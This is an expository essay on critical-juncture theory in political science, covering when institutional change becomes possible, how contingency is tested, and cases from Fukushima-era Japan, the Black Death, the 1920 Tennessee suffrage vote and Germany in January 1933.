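In Japan the window closed because the old coalition recovered. Kan had supported nuclear power before the accident. In April 2011 he first said that Fukushima had changed the situation, and in July he called for a society that could eventually do without nuclear plants. Of the ten people most central to the public debate, he was the only one who took this view. His economy minister, Banri Kaieda, was more central than he was and wanted nuclear power to remain a main source of electricity. Kan lost his ties to the nuclear village and resigned before he could establish a phase-out plan.

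Another chance came in autumn 2012, when a later economy minister, Yukio Edano, worked on an energy reform that included a gradual nuclear phase-out. The governing party endorsed it, but Japan's largest business associations lobbied against any concrete measures, and Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda postponed the reform. Rinscheid and colleagues date the end of the opportunity to this decision. They think belief shifts spread mostly by imitation, somewhat like a stampede, so defectors have to bring others along quickly. Otherwise, defenders of the old rules pressure the defectors until they fall back into line.

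Their measure of centrality does not quite capture this process. It gives a high score to someone whose stated positions are close to those of many others in the newspapers, whether or not that person influences them, and Kan's high score helped him little.

A decision can also close a window. Once the six governments had signed the Treaty of Rome, changing the chapter on the courts would have meant renegotiating a bargain that covered much else. Their own decision restored the constraint, whereas in Japan it returned because people failed to act in time. Soifer's rule that a juncture ends when its permissive conditions disappear covers both cases, but it is harder to apply when a decision closed the window. If a historian's only evidence that the decision closed it is that nobody managed to reverse the decision, the end date depends on the outcome. Even the Japanese date relies on some hindsight,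 since autumn 2012 looks like the last opportunity partly because no later one succeeded.

In *Preparedness, Crisis Management and Policy Change*, Braun studies the euro area between 2008 and 2013 and divides the juncture in an economic crisis into two phases, emergency management and then purposeful institution building. Emergency measures tend to create path dependencies that constrain later institution building. On this account, a juncture can look open from outside when improvised measures have already ruled out much of what reformers want.

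### Events that do both jobs

Soifer's scheme seems to require separate sets of causes for a juncture's opening and its outcome, but Mexico's debt crisis contributed to both. It discredited import substitution and gave new power to the IMF and the American government, which used debt relief to win market reforms from developing countries. If a drought or a war had ruined Mexico's finances without putting it in debt to foreigners, the old policy might still have fallen, but with less pressure to replace it with free trade.

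*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats opening a juncture and deciding its outcome as properties of a single event. An event has necessity properties to the extent that it permits an outcome that would otherwise not have occurred, and sufficiency properties to the extent that it brings the outcome about. It counts as critical only if it is well over 50% necessary or well over 50% sufficient for the outcome, and clearly above zero on both. Even a dramatic shock would not qualify if it only removed an obstacle and did nothing to shape what followed.

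Soifer's terms seem better used to describe two causal roles, both of which a single event can fill. The distinction still matters because a historian who has shown that a crisis removed support for the old arrangement still has to explain why this particular replacement won.

Work on ideas raises a more serious difficulty. Capoccia describes Mark Blyth's study of the Great Depression and the downturn of the 1970s, in which powerful groups persuaded others that they were in a crisis and that it was of a certain type. In the 1970s, business groups successfully presented inflation as the problem, which made anti-inflation policies look like the solution. Capoccia also cites Ronald Krebs, who argues that a small war's effect on a government's executive powers depends largely on how national leaders present the war's purpose and outcome.

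If Blyth and Krebs are right, the same people can loosen a constraint and choose the outcome in the same speech. Soifer's distinction still holds logically, but it is much less useful for dating junctures, because the opening may not come before the struggle over how to use it. This objection is stronger where the constraint was itself a belief than in the case of a default or a flood, where money runs out or a valley fills with water whatever anyone says.

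### Near misses in Soifer's scheme

Soifer counts a juncture as critical only if it produces lasting divergence, while Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses, in which change was possible but did not happen. This disagreement is partly about terminology. Rinscheid and colleagues avoid it by using Capoccia's later term "candidate juncture" for any period in which permissive conditions are present. They then ask why some candidates become critical.

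But the table does not distinguish near misses from other crises without change. Japan was a near miss because it came close to a phase-out in 2012. A country where ministers were free to act but never considered doing so would not be a near miss, although it too would lack productive conditions and change.

Calling productive conditions absent in Japan is also a problem, because the business associations that defeated Edano's reform produced an outcome, the survival of nuclear power. Capoccia and Kelemen treat the restoration of the old arrangement as something that people fought for and won, while the table presents it as what is left over when nothing pushes for change. Capoccia and Kelemen's approach is more convincing here. Researchers who use Soifer's scheme can accommodate it by asking what produced the outcome in every candidate juncture, including those that ended with the old arrangement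 in place.

### Where a prepared proposal fits

A finished proposal exists before the juncture, so it starts out as a possible critical antecedent, an earlier condition that combines with events in the juncture to produce different outcomes in different places. It becomes part of the productive conditions when somebody with the power to decide takes it up. It is not a permissive condition, because it does not normally loosen any constraint. Mexico's free-market economists, for example, could not make the oil price fall.

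Hogan distinguishes policy entrepreneurs, who develop and promote new ideas, from political entrepreneurs, who champion those ideas from a position where they can challenge the existing arrangement. By this definition, Friedman was a policy entrepreneur and Reagan a political one. A proposal is not adopted unless a political entrepreneur takes it up, but a political entrepreneur who has no proposal can borrow one. Hogan notes that people searching for new ideas in a crisis often end up adapting old ones.

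In Soifer's terms, the strong reading of the preparation thesis treats the best-prepared proposal as a sufficient productive condition, so that it wins once a window opens. Nothing in his scheme supports this. Rinscheid and colleagues expect a shock to change minds more readily where alternatives are already circulating, but they also require well-connected people who can bring others with them. Their account fits the weaker readings, in which a proposal limits the options or improves its own chances.

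A proposal can act as a permissive condition when the main constraint is the belief that nothing else is possible. If officials keep a failing policy only because they see no alternative, a credible alternative removes part of what keeps it in place. This is probably the best argument for drafting plans in quiet times, and it differs from Friedman's because he relied on the crisis to loosen constraints.

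Braun's two phases mean that emergency measures taken in the first few weeks may shape which permanent institutions are possible before officials consider a design that took years to prepare. A plan for those weeks might influence the final institution more than a fuller plan that officials read a year later, although people with long-term aims have less reason to write a plan for the emergency.

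## How conditions before the shock shape what follows

In 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident, Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power. A later government postponed the closures, but the country still had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had held national office. Japan had no such law and no such party. Someone who knew only these facts could have guessed which country was more likely to close its reactors after the accident.

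Scholars on the structural side of the debate think many critical junctures work this way. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons made the case in *Informative Regress* (2010), whose title plays on infinite regress, the problem that every cause has an earlier cause. They think historians often stop explaining too early when they end the regress by declaring that the choices in a juncture were open, so that nothing before them needs explaining.

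### Four kinds of earlier condition

Slater and Simmons sort the conditions before a juncture into four types. Descriptive context helps readers follow the story but has no effect on the outcome. Background similarities may be necessary for the outcome, but all the cases share them, so they cannot explain why the cases differ. Rival hypotheses are earlier differences that would explain the later ones regardless of what happened in the juncture. Critical antecedents are earlier differences that combine with events in the juncture to produce different outcomes across the cases.

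The Colliers' study of eight Latin American countries contains examples of each type. The names of the first unions are descriptive context. Rising class conflict and an emerging labour movement are background similarities, because all eight countries had them. A sceptic could trace Argentina's later politics to the structure of its economy and society rather than to how the state dealt with the unions. Collier and Munck report that the Colliers treated this explanation as a rival hypothesis.

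The critical antecedent was the landowners' position, meaning how firmly they controlled rural workers and how much influence they had within the state. In Brazil their control was largely intact when the state turned to the labour question in the 1930s. Reformers there had to accommodate them, left the countryside mostly alone and put the urban unions under official control. In Mexico the revolution had weakened the landowners and mobilized the peasants, so reformers could look for mass support among peasants as well as workers. Landowners' strength made some ways of handling the unions much easier than others, but governments still had to act to create Brazil's system of official unions.

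Of the conditions that precede a juncture, only critical antecedents combine with it to cause the outcome, but they can be hard to distinguish from rival hypotheses, which explain the outcome without the juncture. If landowners' strength perfectly predicted every country's later regime, the juncture would be only an intermediate step, and a historian could leave it out without explaining any less. The Colliers found a looser correspondence than that and made no deterministic claim.

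### The Black Death

In the Latin American case, earlier conditions affected what governments did. Earlier conditions can also make the same event affect countries differently. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson rely on this in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which argues that countries are rich or poor mainly because of their institutions. They define a critical juncture as a major event, or several together, that disrupts a society's balance of political and economic power. As Capoccia summarizes their view, such a shock magnifies small existing differences between nations, which then "drift apart".

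Their best-known example is the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347. Bosshart and Dittmar (2022) estimate that it killed a third of the population in the second half of the century, while the political scientist Ronald Rogowski puts the deaths at some two-thirds by about 1420, after repeated waves. Workers became scarce relative to land and could demand better terms. English landowners resisted. A statute of 1351 ordered workers to accept the wages they had earned before the plague, but employers competing for labour ignored it, and in 1381 an attempt to collect a new tax set off a large revolt. Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work for him, gradually disappeared from England.

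In eastern Europe, landowners instead increased their control over peasants. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, peasants in Mecklenburg, in what is now north-eastern Germany, owed their lords a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550 and three days a week by 1600. Acemoglu and Robinson say the two halves of Europe had differed little in 1346, although eastern lords had somewhat larger estates and were better organized, and eastern towns were smaller and weaker.

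A shortage of workers can either increase or reduce forced labour, as Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky showed in a 2011 model. It makes each worker's output more valuable, so a lord gains more by forcing people to work, but it also gives workers better places to go, so a lord finds it harder to keep them. Which effect is stronger depends on whether towns will take in runaways and whether neighbouring lords will send them back. Western peasants were better placed on both points.

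Historians disagreed about this long before *Why Nations Fail*. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) recounts that Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, credited the shortage of workers with ending serfdom. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that serfdom declined in the west but intensified in the east during the same shortage, so the shortage could not explain either outcome. Later scholars turned to class struggle, state power and the wider institutional framework, but gave a different explanation for each society. This is a weakness of the structural approach, because any two regions in 1346 differed in many small ways, and a historian who already knows the outcome can always find one that seems to have mattered.

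Bosshart and Dittmar reduce this problem by comparing many cities within German-speaking Europe. They argue that the plague shifted income towards the towns and set off conflicts in which feudal lords tried to regain money and power. Self-governing cities held up better in the politically fragmented west, while urban development declined in the east, which settlers had colonized under powerful lords. The division follows the River Elbe and predicts where lords later adopted coercive arrangements in farming. This helps to connect the plague to the steep rise in Mecklenburg's labour dues, which came 150 years later. By then western demand for Baltic grain had given lords a separate reason to want cheap labour.

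Their evidence gives less support to the idea that the earlier differences were small. If lords east of the Elbe were already much more powerful, the two regions might have diverged even without the plague, and the lords' power would be a rival hypothesis. Treating that power as a critical antecedent requires evidence that the regions were on similar courses until 1347.

The shock was also less uniform than the argument requires. *Pandemics and Political Development*, a study of German-speaking central Europe, finds that the areas with the heaviest losses were more likely to develop inclusive political institutions and a more equal distribution of land. Some of the divergence that Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to earlier institutions may therefore come from differences in how many people died.

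### Where structural explanations fall short

Capoccia agrees that scholars should not assume their cases started out alike. But he objects that structural accounts often leave out the politics that connects earlier conditions to the outcome, and he describes three situations in which this omission leads to mistaken conclusions.

Conditions can favour a reform for decades while no politician organizes its supporters, as in Britain before 1832. Reformers can also try and narrowly fail. Capoccia's example is Curt Nichols and Adam Myers's study of American presidents elected in opposition to a weakening political order. These presidents had an unusual chance to assemble a new majority and change what the parties fight about, but not all of them succeeded. And bargaining can produce something nobody wanted, such as the Catholic parties of western Europe, which both the Church and conservative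 politicians had opposed.

The failed reforms are weaker evidence against a structural explanation than the unwanted outcomes. A structural scholar can reply that favourable conditions only make reform more likely, so a few failures are to be expected. The unwanted outcomes are harder to explain, because even someone who knew exactly how strong each side was and what it wanted would have predicted the wrong result. But Slater and Simmons wrote that an antecedent "combines with agency" during the juncture, and never claimed that antecedents are enough. Falleti and Lynch (2009) argue similarly in *Context and causal mechanisms* that causes in general produce their effects only by interacting with a particular setting.

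In *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, Roberts (2017) describes starting with a structural explanation and giving it up. He was writing a book on what happened to Latin American party systems when governments adopted free-market reforms in the 1980s and 1990s. His first draft traced the results to the kind of party system each country had before the debt crisis. Even the severity of the crisis seemed to follow from earlier conditions, because it was worse in countries whose parties had mobilized labour and whose states had led development.

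Roberts's explanation stopped working once protests against the reforms spread. In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives had led the reforms and a major left-wing party had opposed them, so discontented voters could support that party, and the party system stabilised. In Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina, populist or centre-left parties had carried out the reforms and no major left-wing party opposed them, so voters turned to mass protest and new movements. Roberts concluded that these alignments, formed during the juncture, had decided the outcome, and that earlier conditions had only predisposed countries towards one experience or another.

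Roberts's revised account leaves a larger role for earlier conditions than this suggests. Elections and decisions largely determined who carried out the reforms, but a country cannot acquire a major left-wing party in the middle of a debt crisis, so part of what Roberts calls contingent was already in place before the crisis.

### Preparation and inheritance

Prepared proposals count as a critical antecedent only if they differed between the cases and combined with something in the juncture. Many fail the first condition. Anyone in the western democracies could buy Friedman's books, so the books alone are a background similarity and cannot explain why one government followed his advice and another did not. A draft that nobody used during the crisis fails the second condition, so it is descriptive context.

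The Black Death does not support the preparation thesis, although it is sometimes the first example people give when they argue that conditions before a crisis determine its outcome. Landowners in England and eastern Europe wanted much the same thing, cheap workers who could not leave. English landowners had their policy written into law within three years of the plague's arrival, but they lacked the power to enforce it.

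Evidence of this kind concerns inherited structure, meaning the distribution of power and wealth and the organizations that already exist. Deliberate preparation, by contrast, consists of drafts, networks of allies and trained staff that people assembled because they hoped to cause or steer a change. Both come before the juncture, and either could be a critical antecedent. But evidence that strong landlords prevailed doesn't show whether a weak group with a good draft would have done better than a weak group without one.

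Real cases often combine prepared plans with existing political strength. Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out law gave ministers in 2011 a model that officials had already worked through, the kind of preparation Friedman had in mind. But the law existed because the Greens had been strong enough to get it passed, and their strength might have produced a phase-out after Fukushima even without that model.

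The closest evidence on trained staff comes from Anna Grzymala-Busse's *Redeeming the Communist Past*, a study of what became of the ruling communist parties of east central Europe after 1989. Poland's successor party recovered strongly at the polls, while the Czech one changed little. The book attributes such differences to "portable skills" and "usable pasts". Where a party had promoted capable outsiders, experimented with policy and negotiated with its opponents, its leaders knew how to reorganize it, write a programme that addressed voters' concerns and run a campaign.

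People's training before a juncture can therefore matter a great deal during it. The communist parties were trying to run a dictatorship, not to train anyone to win free elections, but some of the habits they taught turned out to be useful afterwards. The case supports investing in able people more than drafting any particular plan. It does not separate the effect of these politicians' skill from the effect of what they inherited, since they also took over what remained of a national organization.

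Money makes it even harder to separate the effects of preparation and structure. Drafts, conferences and salaries cost money, so the best-prepared groups tend to be the richest and best connected, and they would win more often even if their preparation were useless. Preparation also becomes part of the structure over time. A few enthusiasts may found a research institute that, thirty years later, is an established organization with donors and former employees in government.

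A fair test would compare groups of similar strength that faced similar crises, some with a plan ready and some without. Friedman's comparison of Goldwater with Reagan instead holds the programme fixed, so it measures only what the circumstances contributed.

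## What contingency means and how it is tested

Friedman could compare Goldwater with Reagan because American voters judged much the same programme twice, but historians can't make such a comparison for most crises. To find out whether a prepared plan made a difference in a single crisis, they have to ask what would have happened without it. That question is only worth asking if the outcome could have been different. Scholars of critical junctures call such an outcome contingent, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

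### Chance, surprise and real options

Ballinger's *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* (2008) lists eight uses of "contingency" in history and social science. They include chance, free will, chaos, the meeting of separate causes, and plain dependence, as when a job offer is contingent on a reference. Some contradict each other, and Ballinger concluded that the word has too many meanings to be useful. Three of the eight matter most for critical junctures.

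Contingency can mean randomness. In 1916 the historian J. B. Bury imagined two ways Napoleon might have died early in his career. Death by meteorite would have been "the purest of pure contingencies", since nothing connects a meteorite's path with French politics. If an assassin who hated his policies had shot him, his death and his importance would have had some causes in common. But as Ballinger points out, even a collision of unrelated causes need not involve chance in any deep sense, because an observer who knew every path could have predicted it. To call a political decision truly random is to claim that no hidden factor would explain it, which historians can rarely show.

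Mahoney used a different meaning in 2000, when he called an event contingent if existing theory could neither predict nor explain it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, which he wrote with Laura García-Montoya, defines an event as contingent to the extent that it was unexpected given a theory, known causes or common sense. This avoids any claim about randomness. It also makes contingency depend on what the observer knows, so a better theory can make a contingent event an expected one.

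Capoccia and Kelemen took their meaning of contingency from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote of studying "what happened in the context of what could have happened". As Capoccia explains it, contingency means that the people in charge could have decided differently, and that a different decision would have had important consequences for the institution. Earlier conditions limit their options but still leave them a real choice.

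A near miss can be contingent in Isaiah Berlin's sense but not in Mahoney's. Suppose a cabinet comes within one vote of abolishing an institution and then keeps it, as every commentator had predicted. The result is contingent in Berlin's sense because abolition was a real option, but not in Mahoney's because nobody was surprised. A test of the preparation thesis needs near misses, so Berlin's meaning suits it better. However, it is much harder for a historian to show that something else could have happened than to show that an event surprised people.

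Contingency in this sense is in some tension with explanation but does not rule it out. *Contingency and explanation* (2017) observes that explaining an event means finding circumstances that made it necessary or likely, which seems impossible if the event could easily have gone the other way. But a historian can explain a decision, at least, by reporting the reasons someone acted on, while accepting that those reasons did not make the choice certain.

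### Whether a past outcome had a probability

In 2008 Mahoney argued that probability fits single cases badly. A doctor can say that a drug cures 70% of patients because there are many patients to count, but a particular patient either recovers or does not. Likewise, Mahoney wrote, the objective probability of an outcome in a single historical case is "either 1 or 0". He regarded any estimate of the odds made beforehand as subjective. On this view, researchers who study one case or a few should look for causes that were necessary or sufficient for the outcome. Most real causes work only as part of a combination. Mahoney left causes that merely raise the odds to researchers with large samples.

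Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, calls this approach the "inevitability framework" and argues against using it for critical junctures. He observes that people routinely discuss how likely a past event was. Officers reviewing a successful mission want to know whether it nearly failed, and baseball fans distinguish a lucky hit from an easy win.

Historians of critical junctures also write this way. Dunning counted the expressions of likelihood in Collier and Collier's study of Latin American labour movements and found "likely" thirteen times and "more likely" ten times. The study also claimed that some conditions were necessary or sufficient. He found the same mixture in Roberts's book on party systems and in Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after the Second World War.

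Counting words shows how scholars write but not whether they are right to write that way, and Dunning grants that these studies may have drawn mistaken conclusions. He is more persuasive when he says that the framework assumes what researchers should investigate. If every outcome that occurred had a probability of 1, researchers cannot discover that one revolution was almost certain and another a fluke. The framework's supporters also cannot answer the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's objection that a country's chance of staying on a path shrinks with each step.

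Dunning's label, "inevitability", makes Mahoney sound more fatalistic than he is. Mahoney had long treated contingency as a defining feature of critical junctures, and an event that no theory predicted can still be a fact once it has happened. He has also moved closer to Dunning's position. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a single event can have a probability of 80%, meaning that it happens in 80% of the possible versions of the case. Nobody can count possible versions of history, so in practice the figure is a judgement, much like the subjective estimates that Mahoney set aside in 2008.

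The disagreement matters for Capoccia and Kelemen's criticalness formula, which depends on how much a juncture raised an outcome's probability. If that probability had been 1 all along, the juncture could not have raised it, and every score would be zero. The formula must therefore use the probabilities that a well-informed person could have estimated at the time.

It also affects what a historian can learn about preparation from a single crisis. Under Mahoney's 2008 rules, the historian can ask whether being the best prepared was sufficient for a plan's adoption, or whether existing before the crisis was necessary. But those rules can't be used to test the weakest and most plausible version of the preparation thesis, that having a plan ready improves its chances. Dunning's approach allows the historian to conclude, for example, that having a draft ready raised a plan's chance of adoption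 from low to about even. That estimate will still be imprecise, and someone else with the same documents may reach a different one.

### How to test a single decision

Any claim about a cause in a single case implies a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that political scientists with few cases rely on such statements all the time, often without stating them explicitly. One of his examples is Kenneth Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons did not cause the world's division between two superpowers. Waltz supported it by asserting that the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed all other countries militarily even if nobody had split the atom.

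Capoccia sets out what a historian has to establish about a decision, which amounts to a procedure:

1. Identify the people who had the power to decide.
2. List the options open to them at the time, leaving out any that were only hypothetically possible.
3. Judge how close they came to adopting each option they rejected.
4. Work out the likely consequences of each of those options for the institution.

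Historians test for contingency mostly by process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step and looking for evidence of what led from each step to the next. They usually present the result as a narrative. They use a theory to decide what to include, such as who the main actors were and what they wanted.

Some scholars build the narrative around a game-theoretic model, which specifies the moves open to each actor and what that actor stood to gain from them. Such a model can reveal moves that nobody made because everyone foresaw the response. It can also oversimplify, or fit the events without any evidence that people reasoned as it assumes. An ordinary narrative stays closer to the documents but can obscure the decision with too much detail.

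Under the minimal-rewrite rule, historians constructing a counterfactual should change as little of the past as possible. The strict form of the rule allows only options that decision-makers considered and narrowly rejected, and it excludes consequences so distant that other conditions would have changed too. Waltz's world without nuclear fission breaks this rule badly because it would require different physics or a very different history of science.

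The other rule is theoretical consistency. Mahoney requires an alternative that was available and that theory predicted people would choose. This stops historians from inventing a sudden conversion that people had no reason to make. Taken literally, though, the rule is too narrow, because if theory correctly predicted what people did, there is no alternative to examine, even when the vote was close. A looser version seems better. The alternative need not be the predicted choice, but people's behavior in the imagined history must be consistent with well-supported theories of how people behave.

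*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* also judges how necessary or sufficient an event was by how much history would have to change to alter the result. To judge necessity, a historian looks for the smallest change to history that removes the event but leaves the outcome. If only a huge change would do this, the event was close to necessary. To judge sufficiency, the historian keeps the event and looks for the smallest change in the surrounding circumstances that would have prevented the outcome. *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (García-Montoya and Mahoney 2023) adds guidelines for using what theory led people to expect to judge how contingent an event was.

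### The Tennessee vote of August 1920

On 18 August 1920 the Tennessee House of Representatives voted on the Nineteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which forbids denying anyone the vote because of sex. The amendment needed approval from 36 of the 48 states and already had it from 35.

The state senate had already voted in favour, so the decision lay with the 96 House members present. They could ratify the amendment, reject it or put it off. The speaker, Seth Walker, who opposed it, moved to shelve it. The members split 48 to 48 in two successive votes, so his motion failed. In the vote on ratification that followed, Harry Burn, a 24-year-old member who had twice voted to shelve the amendment, voted for it, and it passed by 49 to 47. He told the House the next day that his mother had wanted him to support it. He had a letter from her with him during the vote.

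Burn had a reason for his vote, though few people in the chamber knew of it, so the vote was not random. It was contingent in Mahoney's sense, since anyone counting likely votes that morning would have expected him to vote no. He also could have voted no, which meets the first half of Isaiah Berlin's standard.

The rejected option was one vote from winning. If Burn had voted no, the result would have been a 48 to 48 tie, which would have defeated the amendment. This counterfactual changes only one vote, and it is consistent with theory because legislators usually vote the same way on closely related motions an hour apart. However, each of the other 48 supporters could also have defeated the amendment by voting no, and people remember Burn because he changed sides and had a good story.

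The consequences of a defeat depend on how far ahead one looks. Defeat would probably have kept women in many states from voting in the presidential election, which was eleven weeks away. North Carolina's senate had postponed its own decision the day before, and the governors of Connecticut and Vermont had refused to call their legislatures into special session. But Warren Harding won so easily that these women's absence would hardly have changed the result.

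The legislatures of Connecticut and Vermont were due to meet by early 1921 anyway, and suffragists had pressed for special sessions because they expected both states to ratify. Both did, Connecticut in September 1920 and Vermont in February 1921. Capoccia and Kelemen note that an outcome that is counterfactual in one case may have actually happened in another, so a historian can use these votes as evidence of what would have happened after a defeat in Tennessee. This evidence is imperfect because the amendment was already in force by then and opposing it achieved little. A defeat might also have encouraged opponents elsewhere. Even so, it seems much more likely that a defeat would have delayed ratification by some months than prevented it.

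Burn's vote was close to necessary for women to vote throughout the country in November 1920. Without it, another opponent would have had to change sides, or a stubborn governor would have had to relent within weeks. His vote was probably not necessary for women to vote throughout the country in 1924. The decision could easily have gone either way, but a different one would not have mattered for long. If the outcome is women's suffrage in the long run, the decision therefore fails the second half of Isaiah Berlin's standard.

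Preparation had determined what the members were voting on. The amendment's wording dated from 1878, and forty years of campaigning had brought it within one state of ratification. That work explains why a single vote in Nashville could matter, but it did not determine how Burn would vote.

### Hindsight, missing evidence and distance

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was always likely. Capoccia and Kelemen cite the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who thinks this bias leads scholars who offer structural explanations to overlook how uncertain people were at the time. The historian Henry Ashby Turner also warned that reducing history to impersonal causes lends "a spurious air of high probability" to what happened. The usual remedy is evidence from before the outcome, such as vote counts, private forecasts and the plans officials made in case they lost.

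Historians who look for contingency can make the opposite mistake and believe that everything after a narrow vote depended on it. A vivid description of the vote makes this easier to believe. Burn's letter makes a good story, but Vermont's legislative calendar is better evidence of whether American women would have gained the vote anyway.

The Tennessee case is also unusually well documented, because legislators vote in public. The surviving drafts of Article 177 do not show how close the committee came to leaving the clause out. When the record is that incomplete, a historian may be able to complete the first two steps of the procedure but only guess at the third.

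Missing evidence is a particular problem for the preparation thesis because prepared proposals tend to leave more records than improvised ideas. A finished proposal leaves drafts, covering letters and copies in several offices, while an idea that a minister suggested over dinner and dropped the next morning may leave nothing. A historian who lists the options from surviving papers will therefore find too many prepared proposals, and may wrongly conclude that governments choose only from prepared plans. Diaries and interviews can correct this to some extent, although people who recall a crisis years later know how it ended, which may affect what they remember.

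Even with a perfect record, a counterfactual becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the decision. Capoccia and Kelemen say that the evidence may support informed speculation "at least on the immediate consequences" of another decision. Over longer periods, other people respond to the changed situation, new crises arrive, and each additional guess depends on the ones before it. Yet critical juncture theory is mostly about legacies that last for decades. Researchers can use a counterfactual to show that a government nearly chose another constitution and to describe the following year or two with some confidence, but they cannot use it to show that the other constitution would have lasted for fifty years. That claim needs separate evidence about what keeps such institutions in place, preferably from countries that did choose differently.

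## How much leaders' choices matter

Harry Burn probably changed the date of women's suffrage by a few months, and he was one of 96 legislators. A president or prime minister has more power, and in a crisis few people may be able to stop them. Case studies can show in detail what such people might have done differently, but historians tend to pick cases in which somebody's decision looks important. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken reduced that problem by studying many leaders who died, or narrowly escaped death, by chance.

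### Germany in January 1933

At the start of 1933 Germany no longer had a working parliamentary democracy. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed the chancellors, and since 1930 they had relied heavily on his emergency decrees. The chancellor was now Kurt von Schleicher, an army general. Adolf Hitler led the largest party in parliament, but it was losing votes, and Hindenburg had refused in August and again in November 1932 to make him chancellor.

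Henry Ashby Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) follows the four weeks before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 almost day by day. Capoccia and Kelemen treat the book as a model study of a critical juncture, although Turner did not use the term. He thought that by that January a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime still was. He counted barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered.

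One of them was Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who negotiated with Hitler in order to return to power. Schleicher meanwhile asked Hindenburg to dissolve parliament and postpone new elections. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January. Two days later Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor and Papen vice-chancellor. Papen expected the conservatives, who held most of the cabinet posts, to keep Hitler under control.

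This outcome would have surprised most observers at New Year. HistoryNet quotes Turner's remark that Hitler "had appeared finished" a month earlier, after two in three voters had rejected his party in the last national election. The New York Review of Books, reviewing a later history by Timothy Ryback, notes that Hitler's schemes had consistently failed for six months, until the last days of January.

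Turner thought a military regime could have succeeded because the army was strong enough to keep order and push the Nazis to the margins, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. These are good reasons to think that such a regime could have taken power, but weaker grounds for judging how long it would have lasted. According to the entry for *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* in Uchronia, a catalogue of alternate history, Turner thought that a military government would probably still have fought Poland over the strip of land that cut off East Prussia, but that the world would never have heard of Auschwitz. On this view, some of what Germany did next depended on Hitler, and some reflected aims that the generals shared.

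Capoccia and Kelemen give January 1933 a high score for criticalness because a juncture of one month produced a regime that lasted twelve years. But their formula uses the time from the juncture to the outcome, not how long the outcome lasted. If the outcome is a fully consolidated Nazi regime, a reasonable date is August 1934, when Hindenburg died and Hitler took over his powers. The temporal leverage is then about 2.9 (the logarithm of 18 months) instead of about 5.0 (the logarithm of 144). January 1933 still scores well because Hitler's chances rose so sharply that month.

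### Britain before the Reform Act

Schleicher and Papen faced an emergency only a few years old, whereas the demand for reform in Britain was decades old by 1832. Capoccia reports Ertman's finding that this demand grew during economic distress and shrank during prosperity or national emergency. If pressure alone could produce reform, it should have done so at one of its earlier peaks, so Ertman looks to Wellington and Peel for an explanation.

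Neither Wellington nor Peel wanted parliamentary reform. In 1829, when Wellington was prime minister and Peel home secretary, they dropped their long opposition to letting Catholics sit in Parliament, and the reversal split their party. In November 1830 Wellington told the House of Lords that the system of representation needed no improvement. His government fell two weeks later, and the Whigs who replaced it introduced the reform bill.

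Other researchers give more weight to pressure from outside Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines how members of the House of Commons voted on 22 March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 votes to 301. It finds that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also had selfish reasons to support the bill, especially those from counties that stood to gain seats, and violent unrest had some influence when it happened in towns. *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, also by Aidt and Franck, finds that political violence affected the general election later that year.

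Morrison (2011), in *Channeling the "Restless Spirit of Innovation"*, points out that earlier revolts had united the British elite against concessions, so the threat of revolt cannot fully explain the concessions of the early 1830s. But Morrison attributes the elite's failure to unite in those years to a long process of state reform, so the choices of Wellington and Peel explain less of the outcome.

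The reform bill's majority of one in March 1831 is weaker evidence of contingency than it looks. The government lost a vote on the bill in April, called an election and won it easily, so it might well have done the same after a defeat in March. Wellington's and Peel's decisions probably explain why reformers took office in 1830 rather than some years later. Public pressure better explains why the bill survived once they were in office.

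### Parties that neither side wanted

Leaders' choices can also matter when no leader gets the result he wanted. Stathis Kalyvas showed this in *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe* (1996), a study of confessional parties, which organize voters around a religion. In the late nineteenth century, liberals in several European countries attacked the Catholic Church's role in schools and public life. The Church responded by organizing lay Catholics, and conservative politicians welcomed these groups' help in elections.

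Neither the Church nor its conservative allies wanted a Catholic party. The Church did not want to share its authority over Catholics with politicians, and the conservatives did not want to depend on a religious movement. But their alliance won elections, which gave Catholic activists a body of voters and an identity of their own. The activists used these to build parties that neither the Church nor the conservatives could control.

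According to Capoccia, Kalyvas concluded that earlier conditions had at best an indirect effect on whether such a party formed. France had conditions that seemed to favour one, but none formed there. The result depended on a series of moves that each made sense to the people making them.

As with Article 177, those in power did not foresee the results of their decisions. Papen, too, got the cabinet he had negotiated, but within months he had lost all control over it.

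### Leaders who died in office

A country's economic record under different leaders does not show what each of them contributed, because the economy also affects who governs. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, for example, and coups are less common when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They assumed the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is unrelated to the state of the economy.

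Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Seventy-seven had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of those deaths had enough economic data to analyze. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates for many reasons, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than it usually did in the same countries.

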